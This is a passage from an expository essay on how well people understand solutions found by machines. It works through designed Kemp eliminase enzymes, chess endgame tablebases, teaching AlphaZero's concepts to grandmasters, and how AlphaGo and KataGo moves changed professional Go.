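| KE59, improved | 2012 | Stabilizing mutations and 16 rounds of evolution | Up to 600,000 | |
| HG3 | 2012 | Computer design | 430 | 0.68 |
| HG3.17 | 2013 | 17 rounds of evolution | 230,000 | 700 |
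| Des27 | 2025 | Computer design | 130 | Below 1 |
| Des27.7 | 2025 | Des27 with a redesigned active site | 12,700 | 2.85 |
| Des27.7 with leucine at position 113 | 2025 | One further change | 123,000 | 30 |
| Median natural enzyme | | Natural selection | About 100,000 | About 10 |

Researchers compared the structures of the improved enzymes with the originals and simulated how they move. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* lists their explanations: the improved enzymes bound the molecule more tightly, held the catalytic residues in a better position, or were more stable. Each explanation is plausible, but any of these changes could accompany a faster enzyme without being the reason it is faster.

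### What 17 rounds of evolution changed

HG3.17 is the best-studied case. Its discoverers published it with a crystal structure in 2013. According to *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design*, HG3.17's active site closely resembled the ideal one that designers had been aiming for, but their software had not found it. The catalytic base lined up well with the substrate, and a new residue, glutamine at position 50, formed a hydrogen bond that stabilized the transition state.

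In *How directed evolution reshapes energy landscapes in enzymes to boost catalysis* (2020), Otten, Pádua and colleagues found that HG3 and its descendants switch slowly between an active shape and an inactive one, in which part of the backbone blocks the active site. The natural protein that the designers started from shows only the inactive shape. The designers' mutations produced the active shape through a lucky flip of the backbone.

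Evolution reduced the inactive share of the enzyme at room temperature from about 25% to 5%. Raising the active share from 75% to 95% makes the enzyme only about 1.3 times faster, so this change explains little of the total gain in efficiency, which Otten and colleagues put at 200-fold.

Most of the gain came from better order within the active shape. In HG3, the base points in many useless directions. Otten and colleagues predicted from the structures that two of the 17 mutations corrected much of this disorder. One is the glutamine at position 50, which holds the transition state in place. The other replaces the methionine at position 84 with cysteine, which is shorter and lets a neighbouring side chain settle where it keeps the base pointing the right way.

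The researchers then put the mutations into the original HG3. The glutamine alone made it 1.5 times as active, and the cysteine alone had no effect. Together they sped up the chemical step about 30-fold and raised the overall efficiency tenfold. The prediction and this experiment meet the test for "mechanism traced", seven years after the first report of HG3.17.

The experiment also shows how a rebuilding test can mislead. Adding only the glutamine to HG3 had little effect, but changing it back to the original residue in HG3.17 made that enzyme 40 times less efficient. An important mutation can do little without its partner, so a failed rebuild is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful one is in its favour.

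HG3.17 is also not the only good solution. In *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, Patsch and colleagues (2024) took only five rounds to evolve a Kemp eliminase that had similar activity but differed from HG3.17 at 29 positions. As with Linden's antennas, an explanation of one design's details may not apply to another design that works equally well.

An explanation of evolved mutations is more useful when it changes how people design proteins. *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution* (2020) reported that software could reproduce the effects of HG3's evolution if it considered a range of protein shapes instead of one. The test was retrospective because the researchers already knew which enzyme had evolved.

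### The designs of 2025

A harder test is to design a fast enzyme from scratch. Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, did this without directed evolution. They combined fragments of related natural proteins into thousands of barrel-shaped backbones, stabilized these, and fitted the theozyme into them. Of the 73 designs they tested, three had measurable activity, and the best two had efficiencies of only 130 and 210. They then used software to redesign the active sites of these two and tested 18 new versions. The best, Des27.7, reached 12,700, and its crystal structure closely matched the designed active site.

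The team relied on several older explanations. One was that the base must be positioned precisely, which requires a stable protein around it. Another was that the base reacts faster when it is shielded from water. The software scored designs partly on this shielding, even though burying a charged residue makes the protein less stable.

Listov and colleagues omitted the polar residue that earlier designs usually included to steady the transition state, as glutamine 50 does in HG3.17. They left it out because a water molecule can do the same job, and a misplaced polar residue can weaken the base. They also simulated the protein's motions only after designing it, although Otten and colleagues had advised doing this during design.

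The researchers tested some of their assumptions by undoing parts of the design. Removing the base stopped the enzyme from working but made it stable enough to survive boiling. A version with the designed active site but without the stabilizing mutations had an efficiency of 2,900, less than a quarter of Des27.7's, so stability did contribute to speed.

For almost two decades, designers had included an aromatic residue, which has a flat ring, to hold the similarly flat molecule. Listov and colleagues had required one in every design. But when they replaced the one in Des27.7 with leucine, which has no ring, the efficiency rose about tenfold to 123,000. Their software had rated the two residues about equally, so it had not predicted the improvement. They suggest that the leucine hardly has to move when the molecule binds, whereas the aromatic residue has to turn.

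Des27.7 was a successful design based partly on a wrong explanation. The team discovered the error only by changing the aromatic residue. Without that test, the design's efficiency would have seemed to support including the residue.

The final enzyme matches typical natural enzymes, but its turnover of 30 per second is far below the 700 reported for HG3.17. Designers can now explain much of what makes a Kemp eliminase fast, but they cannot write a good sequence without an optimizer, so the series has not met the strict test for "principle found".

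### Proteins from deep learning

Many designers now use neural networks trained on large collections of known proteins. In an early method called hallucination, a program mutates a random sequence until a structure-prediction network predicts a definite shape for it. RFdiffusion starts with randomly placed residues and, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) describes, gradually turns them into a realistic backbone. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences for that backbone. Designers then use AlphaFold2 to predict how each sequence will fold and discard those whose predicted folds look wrong. *De novo protein design* (2026) calls this workflow relatively mature.

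Many of the resulting proteins are extremely stable, probably in part because they are so regular. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* (2025) compared 5,996 RFdiffusion backbones for one common fold with the same number from a physics-based method and with 44 natural proteins. The RFdiffusion backbones were closer to an idealized form of the fold than the physics-based or natural ones. Natural proteins need kinks and irregular loops to function, and these often make them less stable. The valine experiment also suggests that a regular backbone can matter more than a tightly packed core, though that protein came from Rosetta rather than a neural network.

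Designed proteins' reputation for stability is also partly a selection effect, because the very stable ones that people study are those that passed laboratory tests. Laboratory success rates are often below 10%, according to *RINAMI* (2026), and a major reason is that many sequences do not fold stably into the intended shape. Others clump together or fold into a shape that does not work. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (2026) notes that designs made of helices tend to succeed more often than those with many sheets.

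What the networks learn may help explain the failures. *Beyond native sequence recovery* (2026) describes sequence-design networks as learning which sequences are probable for a given backbone. A protein is stable only if its intended shape has much lower energy than all the alternatives, and a sequence can be probable for its backbone without meeting this condition. Ferrari and colleagues likewise note that networks trained to predict shapes predict stability poorly unless given additional data.

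It is unclear whether anyone can state the rules that these networks use. *Role of backbone strain in de novo design* (2021) describes some rules that people had already worked out for ideal proteins. These relate the local shape of the chain to how helices pack against sheets, and designers used them to make several new folds. RFdiffusion's regular backbones may well obey similar rules. But as the dispute over group multiplication showed, finding a familiar pattern in what a network does does not establish how the network does it. Network-designed proteins that pass laboratory tests therefore count as "verified", unless someone has traced the mechanism of a particular one.

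### Better understanding or better optimizers

The progress from KE07 to Des27.7 does not by itself show that biochemists understood enzymes better. Software also improved between 2008 and 2025, and a better search could have produced faster enzymes even if the explanations had stayed the same.

Some of Listov and colleagues' results support this objection. Their first designs were only about as efficient as the best of 2008. The top one reached 210, compared with 163 for KE59. The big improvement came from redesigning the active site with software, and nobody could tell in advance which version would be best. The 12 new versions of Des27 had efficiencies from 21 to 12,700, and four were worse than the original. The team found only after measuring them all that versions with tighter packing around the base were generally more efficient.

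Newer optimizers do not always produce better enzymes, however. Listov and colleagues report that recent enzymes built in AI-generated proteins had turnover rates of only 0.03 to 0.7 per second, compared with 30 per second for their own best enzyme. The comparison is rough because those enzymes catalyse other reactions, some of which may be harder.

Experiments without a search avoid the objection. Otten and colleagues used an account of how the enzyme works to choose two mutations to put into HG3, so a better optimizer cannot explain the gain. However, they chose from 17 mutations that evolution had already found, which is much easier than coming up with two good mutations from scratch.

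*De Novo Design of a Highly Stable Ovoid TIM Barrel* (2022) comes closer to that. Its researchers studied natural barrel-shaped proteins, formed a simple hypothesis about what makes some barrels oval, and used it to design new ones. They tested a small set, and all were soluble and stable. Software still chose the sequences, but people could state the idea behind the shape.

Ferrari and colleagues used statistical models to suggest pairs of mutations that would make two designed proteins more cooperative without making them less stable, and tested them against random pairs. Among the variants they could measure, 16 of the 74 suggested ones improved both properties, compared with 3 of the 44 random ones. The models that predicted cooperativity best used features that people had defined, such as how compact a protein is, rather than the internal numbers of a protein language model. For stability,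 the language model's numbers worked better. The best models explained 16–24% of the variation in cooperativity; measurement noise would have limited a perfect model to about 75%.

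## Experiments in teaching experts what chess machines know

Chess offers a more direct test of an explanation than biochemistry, where researchers can test an explanation of one protein by building another. An expert who has understood a chess machine's idea should be able to find good moves in new positions without the machine. Researchers have been trying to teach experts such ideas since the 1980s, first with tables of perfect play and later with a neural network.

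### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, and the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program builds the table backwards from the end of the game. It marks every position where Black is in checkmate, then every position where White can checkmate in one move, then every position where all of Black's moves lead to one of those, and so on. When the program can't mark any more positions, White cannot force a win from any that are still unmarked.

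The program also records how many moves each win takes. To play perfectly, White looks up the position each legal move leads to and chooses the move with the lowest number, while Black chooses the one with the highest. That number is the only reason for the move. Massalin's superoptimizer also worked by trying everything, but it produced four instructions that Massalin could read, whereas a table for five pieces can have more than a hundred million entries, too many to read.

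### Two bishops against a knight

For more than a century, chess players believed that a king and two bishops could not normally beat a king and a knight. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed a fortress, a defensive set-up that the attacker supposedly cannot break. Black puts the knight diagonally next to a corner square and keeps the king beside it. In 1983, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed the table for this ending and found that White generally wins, even against the fortress. White may need as many as 66 moves to win the knight and 78 to give mate.

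John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine EG, published a description of one of the longest wins that November. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a king or bishop that is short of squares, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Over about 14 moves, White slowly drives Black out of the centre, and Black retreats into the fortress.
3. In about eight moves, White reaches one of only four known positions that force Black's king out of the fortress for good.
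4. Black's king tries to escape for more than 20 moves, and often seems about to succeed, but ends up at the edge of the board.
5. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves, whether it stays near its king or runs away.

The description of the third phase comes close to a traced mechanism, because it identifies the positions that break the fortress and anyone can check them against the table. The fourth phase is the longest, and Roycroft wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". Readers of the description will know roughly what happens in that phase but not which move to play.

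Roycroft then tried to master the ending by studying it with the database, which could give a correct answer about any position. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, was running a project on whether people could learn from such tables. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that a later test of Roycroft's play showed "at least partial mastery" but not command of the whole ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie considered Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar, yet five years after the discovery he still had not mastered part of the ending. Michie and Ivan Bratko also used this ending in a 1987 paper on how machines might synthesize knowledge for people.

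The grandmaster John Nunn later used Ken Thompson's tables to write three books, published between 1992 and 1995, in which he tried to reduce the tables to advice that a player can use during a game. The books cover more than twenty combinations of pieces, including two bishops against a knight. Another test like Roycroft's would be needed to show whether a reader can then beat the best defence.

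Players also have less reason to learn the longest wins than they once did. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The international chess federation raised the limit to 75 for this ending in 1988 because of the tables, but returned it to 50 in 1992. In 1988 the ending as a whole still rated "verified", though one phase had been largely traced. Nunn's books may have raised that grade.

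### Three accounts of one win

Roycroft and the Michies next tried queen against two bishops, an ending they thought would be even harder for people. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts a winning line of the maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and the 1988 report prints their answers without names.

One of the three saw no special phases in the play. Another divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third after moves 10 and 43. They also disagreed about White's king. The first thought it did little, while the second described one phase as mainly the king's march to the centre.

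The second analyst, who wrote the fullest answer, recognized every manoeuvre it discussed as one that players already knew, but found no pattern in their order and suspected there was none. The analyst also wondered whether the phases were really in the play or were something people invent so that they can teach it. The disagreement among the three analysts somewhat supports this doubt. Each account was plausible, but none included a prediction about other positions that someone could check against the database.

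The analyst learned one useful fact from the computer, that White wins unless Black reaches a particular set-up. Two analysts had studied that set-up in the 1760s and concluded that it was a draw, which the database seemed to confirm.

The same reply pointed out that a player needs only an organized procedure that works, not the shortest win. A tablebase ranks a chaotic-looking win in 40 moves above a simple one in 45, so some of the strangeness of its moves comes from the objective of winning as quickly as possible. People could therefore understand how to win an ending without understanding the tablebase's moves.

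### A concept that a program invented and a person named

Michie wanted programs to produce knowledge in a form that both computers and people could use. Michie and Hayes-Michie considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control without such knowledge. They hoped that programs would eventually find concepts in chess endings that no human had mastered, and that these concepts could then be taught to experts.

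The most promising tool was CIGOL, a program written by their colleague Stephen Muggleton. In one session, a user gave it a position with White's king on c4, White's rook on h1 and Black's king on d5. The position was illegal because kings may never stand next to each other, but CIGOL did not have this rule. The user then gave it a second illegal position, with both kings one row higher.

CIGOL first output a rule that any position with the rook on h1 and the kings in those two columns was illegal. The user rejected it. CIGOL then created a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent", and CIGOL used the term in its rule.

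This method builds an explanation as the program learns, and a person checks each step. But any beginner already knows that kings cannot touch. The researchers had deliberately started with an easy problem, which has 262,144 possible arrangements of the pieces, compared with about a hundred million for the queen ending. By the end of 1988 they had not extracted a new concept from the queen ending or taught one to a master.

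### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Tables with more pieces contain much longer wins. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which a rook and knight beat two knights, but White needs 243 moves to make a decisive capture or give mate. Later work put the distance to mate at 262 moves. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece win that takes 517 moves to reach a decisive capture or mate, and the seven-piece tables of 2012 include a forced mate in 549.

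No one seems to have explained these wins, even with a rough division into phases like Roycroft's, so they remain at "verified" after 35, 20 and 14 years. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in Stiller's wins no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

These wins may follow a plan that is too slow for people to notice. There may also be no plan, and each move may be best only because of a huge number of separate facts about what happens next. The table is consistent with both. A short set of rules that always won, even if it took longer, would show that a simpler explanation exists. But a player could claim a draw long before the end of any of these wins, so there is little practical reason to look for such rules.

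### How to find a concept in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead along many lines of play. Unlike a tablebase, the network has to handle positions that weren't in its training games, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find some of this general knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2025.

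The researchers started with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. Any idea behind the stronger version's choice was probably one AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected.

At each layer, the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. In the layer they used most, the list has 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, for which

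v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Keeping the total small forces most of the weights to zero, so that v picks out as little as possible. (A v made up entirely of zeros would satisfy this condition, so a working version also has to require some gap between the two sides.) If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality points the other way.

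The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On a standard collection of strategic positions, the inequalities held for about 90% of the test examples. When they shifted the network's activations in the direction of a concept, AlphaZero solved more puzzles about that concept. This is good evidence that the network uses at least some of these directions to choose its moves.

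### Filtering the concepts

Many of the directions the method finds are useless because they represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. A student trained on examples of the concept improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

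The second filter was for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k of the human directions, and again from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score was

(error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions).

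They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

The novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some grandmasters may already know the idea, since players can know things that seldom appear in a sample of games. One concept involved using a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge is familiar in human chess. They thought the new part was how AlphaZero combined this with a later queen sacrifice.

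### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest players. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

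Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages and don't say which player got which score. The percentages are consistent with three of the players getting 12 puzzles per round and the fourth getting 16.

| Player | Before studying | After studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
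| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

One puzzle shows what a player could learn. The natural square for White's bishop is e3, and the grandmaster put it there. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then back to e3. This takes an extra move but leaves Black's pawn on h6. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost in the same line.

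That comparison is as good a test as Thompson's clamping of logic cells, because it changes one part of the position and shows that the plan depends on it. For this puzzle, then, the mechanism counts as traced. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster also explained how White could attack the pawn on h6. The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first round and two of four in the last.

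Another concept was about gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first round but not in one from the last. In the later puzzle, the player rejected a pawn advance because Black's rook seemed to have a good reply. In AlphaZero's calculations, that reply left the rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned this concept.

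### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

All four players improved, raising their combined score from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But almost half of the gain came from player 1, who had scored zero and so could not have done worse. Player 4 gained only one puzzle, and the combined gain of players 2, 3 and 4, from 13 to 19 out of 40, could easily be luck.

The last round also used different puzzles from the first. This kept players from relying on remembered answers, but the new puzzles may have been easier. If half the players had started with each set, differences in difficulty would have tended to cancel out.

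The more serious problem is that the grandmaster study had no control group. In their tests on networks, Schut and colleagues trained some student networks on random positions, but they did not ask any grandmasters to study random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the players learned the intended concepts, became more familiar with AlphaZero's general style, or learned that the answer to these puzzles was usually not the most natural move.

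The scoring could also have hidden some learning. In the last round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. AlphaZero's moves are very strong but not proven to be best, whereas the database that Roycroft studied gave the true result of every position. A player who found an equally good alternative to AlphaZero's move would have got no credit.

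Even if the whole gain was real, it applies only to concepts that passed the filters. The 97.6% that failed the first filter included familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position, so 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people cannot learn. But the filter would also have removed any real idea that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. A grandmaster would probably find those ideas hardest, and the experiment did not test them.

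The study gives modest evidence that experts can pick up a machine's ideas from about a dozen examples. It does not provide the rules behind those ideas. Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles to avoid having to put the concepts into words. Results from four people solving puzzles also fall well short of showing that the ideas were "absorbed".

### Human concepts in a network's deeper layers

A grandmaster may find it easier to learn from a network that represents positions in familiar terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six human concepts in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The concepts included control of the centre and knights on well-protected advanced squares. For each concept, they trained simple detectors to tell from the network's internal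 numbers whether a position contained it.

The detectors' accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, not much better than guessing. They also did worse on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. For the knight concept, the best detector's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. The network itself plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess.

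Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human as its play improves. Their experiment does not quite show this, because a deeper layer is a later step in the same calculation, not a stronger player. The last layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may have already used the information about the centre and no longer need it.

Fading does not occur in every chess network either. When Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero on the same collection of strategic positions, their inequalities still held for 90–92% of examples in its last layers. The percentages for the two networks measure somewhat different things, and AlphaZero's network guides a search and has a different design, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters. The comparison does suggest that how far a network drifts from human concepts depends on how people build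 and train it, not just on how well it plays.

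## Records of how machine moves entered human play

Schut and colleagues could ask players about AlphaZero's moves, but their study included only four grandmasters. Tournament records cover thousands of players over decades and show which machine moves people took up and how soon. They don't include players' reasons, so we can't use them to tell whether a player understood a good move or just copied it.

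### An opening in backgammon

Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. An opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the start. Around 1991 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network called TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. The training moved the network's estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

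For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", using the 1 to place a lone checker on their own 5 point in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon preferred to use the 1 to split its two rearmost checkers. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, recounts how experts tested this. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with random dice and compares the average results. Splitting had the better average. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared.

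The usual reason given for splitting is that slotting risks too much. After a 2-1 slot, the opponent can hit the checker on the 5 point with 15 of the 36 rolls: the 11 that contain a 4, the two ways to roll 3-1, and 1-1 and 2-2. That hit loses 20 steps of progress, while a hit on one of the split checkers loses only one or two. The reason is plausible, but Tesauro reports no test of it, and a rollout shows only which play is better, not why. On a strict reading, the split was still only "verified" after going from novelty to standard practice in three years.

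Another result gave players more general advice, which they could use in new positions without a computer. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would instead have used half the roll to move a pair of checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point, although players considered the 21 point the better defensive position. TD-Gammon's play came out ahead in a rollout by nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts accepted the result. Tesauro concluded from results like this that the 17 point is generally a much better place to hold than people had realized. This advice is therefore closer to a principle, though it does not explain what makes the 17 point good.

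### A chess move that came from a bug

Experts can also find a reason where there is none. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was losing the first game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when it made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Its operators resigned one move later. According to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and an assistant studied the move that night and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated that the natural alternative would also lose, to a checkmate about 20 moves ahead.

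Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that the cause was a bug. The program had failed to choose a move, and a fallback had picked a legal one at random. This is one person's testimony, given long after the match. IBM retired the machine, so nobody can replay the position on it. Still, Campbell was in a position to know and had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. The move did nothing to delay defeat. It belongs with the cases that people have explained away, in this case after at most 15 years.

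Kasparov was the best player in the world and his explanation was coherent, so people would have mistaken it for real understanding if nobody had asked the programmers.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which was traditionally thought to give the opponent too much territory underneath.

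One of AlphaGo's networks was trained on human games to predict strong players' moves. David Silver, who led the project, told Wired that this network estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The estimate doesn't measure how good the move was.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of how people reacted to AlphaGo's move. Silver recalls that some professionals thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues and stopped abruptly when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, says they spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

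Silver's explanation is that the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the pattern was decisive. It used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, to analyze the game, and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning rose most at move 50, not move 37. AlphaGo had Black and played the odd-numbered moves, so move 50 was Lee's, and the rise presumably reflects a mistake by him.

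Move 37 can be a good move even if it barely changed an engine's estimate. The estimate already assumes that the player will find a good move, so good moves usually leave it about the same, and big jumps come from errors. To explain the move, someone would have to shift the surrounding stones and predict when the fifth-line shoulder hit stops working. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the move is still classed as "verified" ten years later, although Silver says that the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

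### The early corner invasion

The early 3-3 invasion is a less famous innovation, but a much better explained one. Players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. An opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner. Teachers had long advised against doing this early, because it gives the other player a wall of stones facing the centre while the board is still mostly empty.

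In January 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo played 60 games online under the name Master, and it made the invasion in the opening. In *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017), published that April, Baker and Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, explained what had changed. The textbook sequence includes four stones that settle the corner but also strengthen the opponent's wall. AlphaGo left them out. This makes the corner slightly less secure, but the invader can either escape along the side or finish the old sequence later, and the opponent cannot stop both. The opponent also gains only moderate influence over the centre.

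This explanation specifies which stones matter, so anyone can check it by putting them back and comparing the positions. Baker and Fan give no figures for such a comparison, but their account, which came about three months after the online games, is arguably enough for "mechanism traced".

Professionals tried the invasion almost at once. The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017) describes gasps from viewers on 23 May 2017, when Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, used it against AlphaGo on the seventh move. The article calls AlphaGo the only player known to risk it, but Baker and Fan had already shown an official game in which a professional did. Silver told an interviewer in 2020 that top players study the corner sequences of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, and that these have become the new norms. According to the textbook *Learning to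 Play* (2026), there are also books on the new theory. People therefore teach these ideas, but players can repeat a known sequence without being able to create a new one, so this evidence is not enough to classify the ideas as "absorbed".

### Seventy years of professional decisions

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), looked for new moves as well as better ones. They examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after each choice. The quality of the player's decision was

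100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the decision scores 97%.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games. A game that first departed from earlier games at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall over time because, as the number of earlier games grows, it takes more moves to reach a new sequence.

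Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years and rose clearly after 2016–2017. Novelty rose sharply at about the same time. Before then, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game; afterwards, they were 0.09 points worse. New moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

Players might simply have memorized what the programs did, so Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

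- About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. They removed these, and the rest still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had become unique, so nobody could have memorized a reply to the exact position. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices.
- They added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, dated just before 2016, so that copied novelties would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

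These checks rule out rote copying as the whole explanation, but they do not show that players knew why their moves were better. Someone who has looked at thousands of a program's moves may develop a feel for good shapes and apply it in new positions without being able to state a rule. Separately, KataGo learned in much the same way as the programs that players study, so if players picked up a bias that these programs share, the index would count it as improvement.

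### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

For the first year and a half, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use the program to analyze other positions. Such analysis became possible with Leela Zero, a free program released on 25 October 2017 that anyone could run. For any position, it listed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue.

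*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared the two periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. By Leela Zero's estimate, the players' moves gave them, on average, a winning chance 3.5 percentage points lower than its own moves would have. The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release. All of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. From there to the 140th, the players did no better than before AlphaGo.

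Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where Go players had little access to programs like Leela Zero. Players who were serving improved significantly in only one month, while the others improved steadily after Leela Zero appeared. This is useful evidence that the program mattered, since a general change in the game should have affected both groups. But soldiers also played less and had less contact with other professionals, so a lack of exposure to their colleagues' new ideas may have held them back as much as a lack of access to the program.

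Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the programs' reasoning. The writer Henrik Karlsson suggests nearly the opposite, that free programs let players absorb large numbers of examples without needing reasons at all. Karlsson's impression from online forums was that people mostly use the software to find their worst mistakes. A strong amateur replied that when better players see a move that looks refutable, they play the refutation against the program and find the nearby stone that makes the refutation fail. Players who do this are working out why the move works. Neither study recorded how players used the software, so the studies don't show how common this is.

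Some of the improvement after October 2017 may also have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games, if players needed a year and a half to learn from them. The soldiers are some evidence against this, since those who enlisted after 2016 had presumably seen the same games.

### Go up to 2026

The change looks smaller in longer records. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024 and compared each year's mix of opening moves with the previous year's. The difference spiked in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo. This shows that openings stopped changing so fast, but not that players went back to the old ones. The main measure covers only the first two moves of each game, and a further check covers moves three to five, so Ke Jie's corner invasion would not appear in either.

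*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) uses the same history as a warning against blaming AI alone for making players more alike. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before AlphaGo, as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones.

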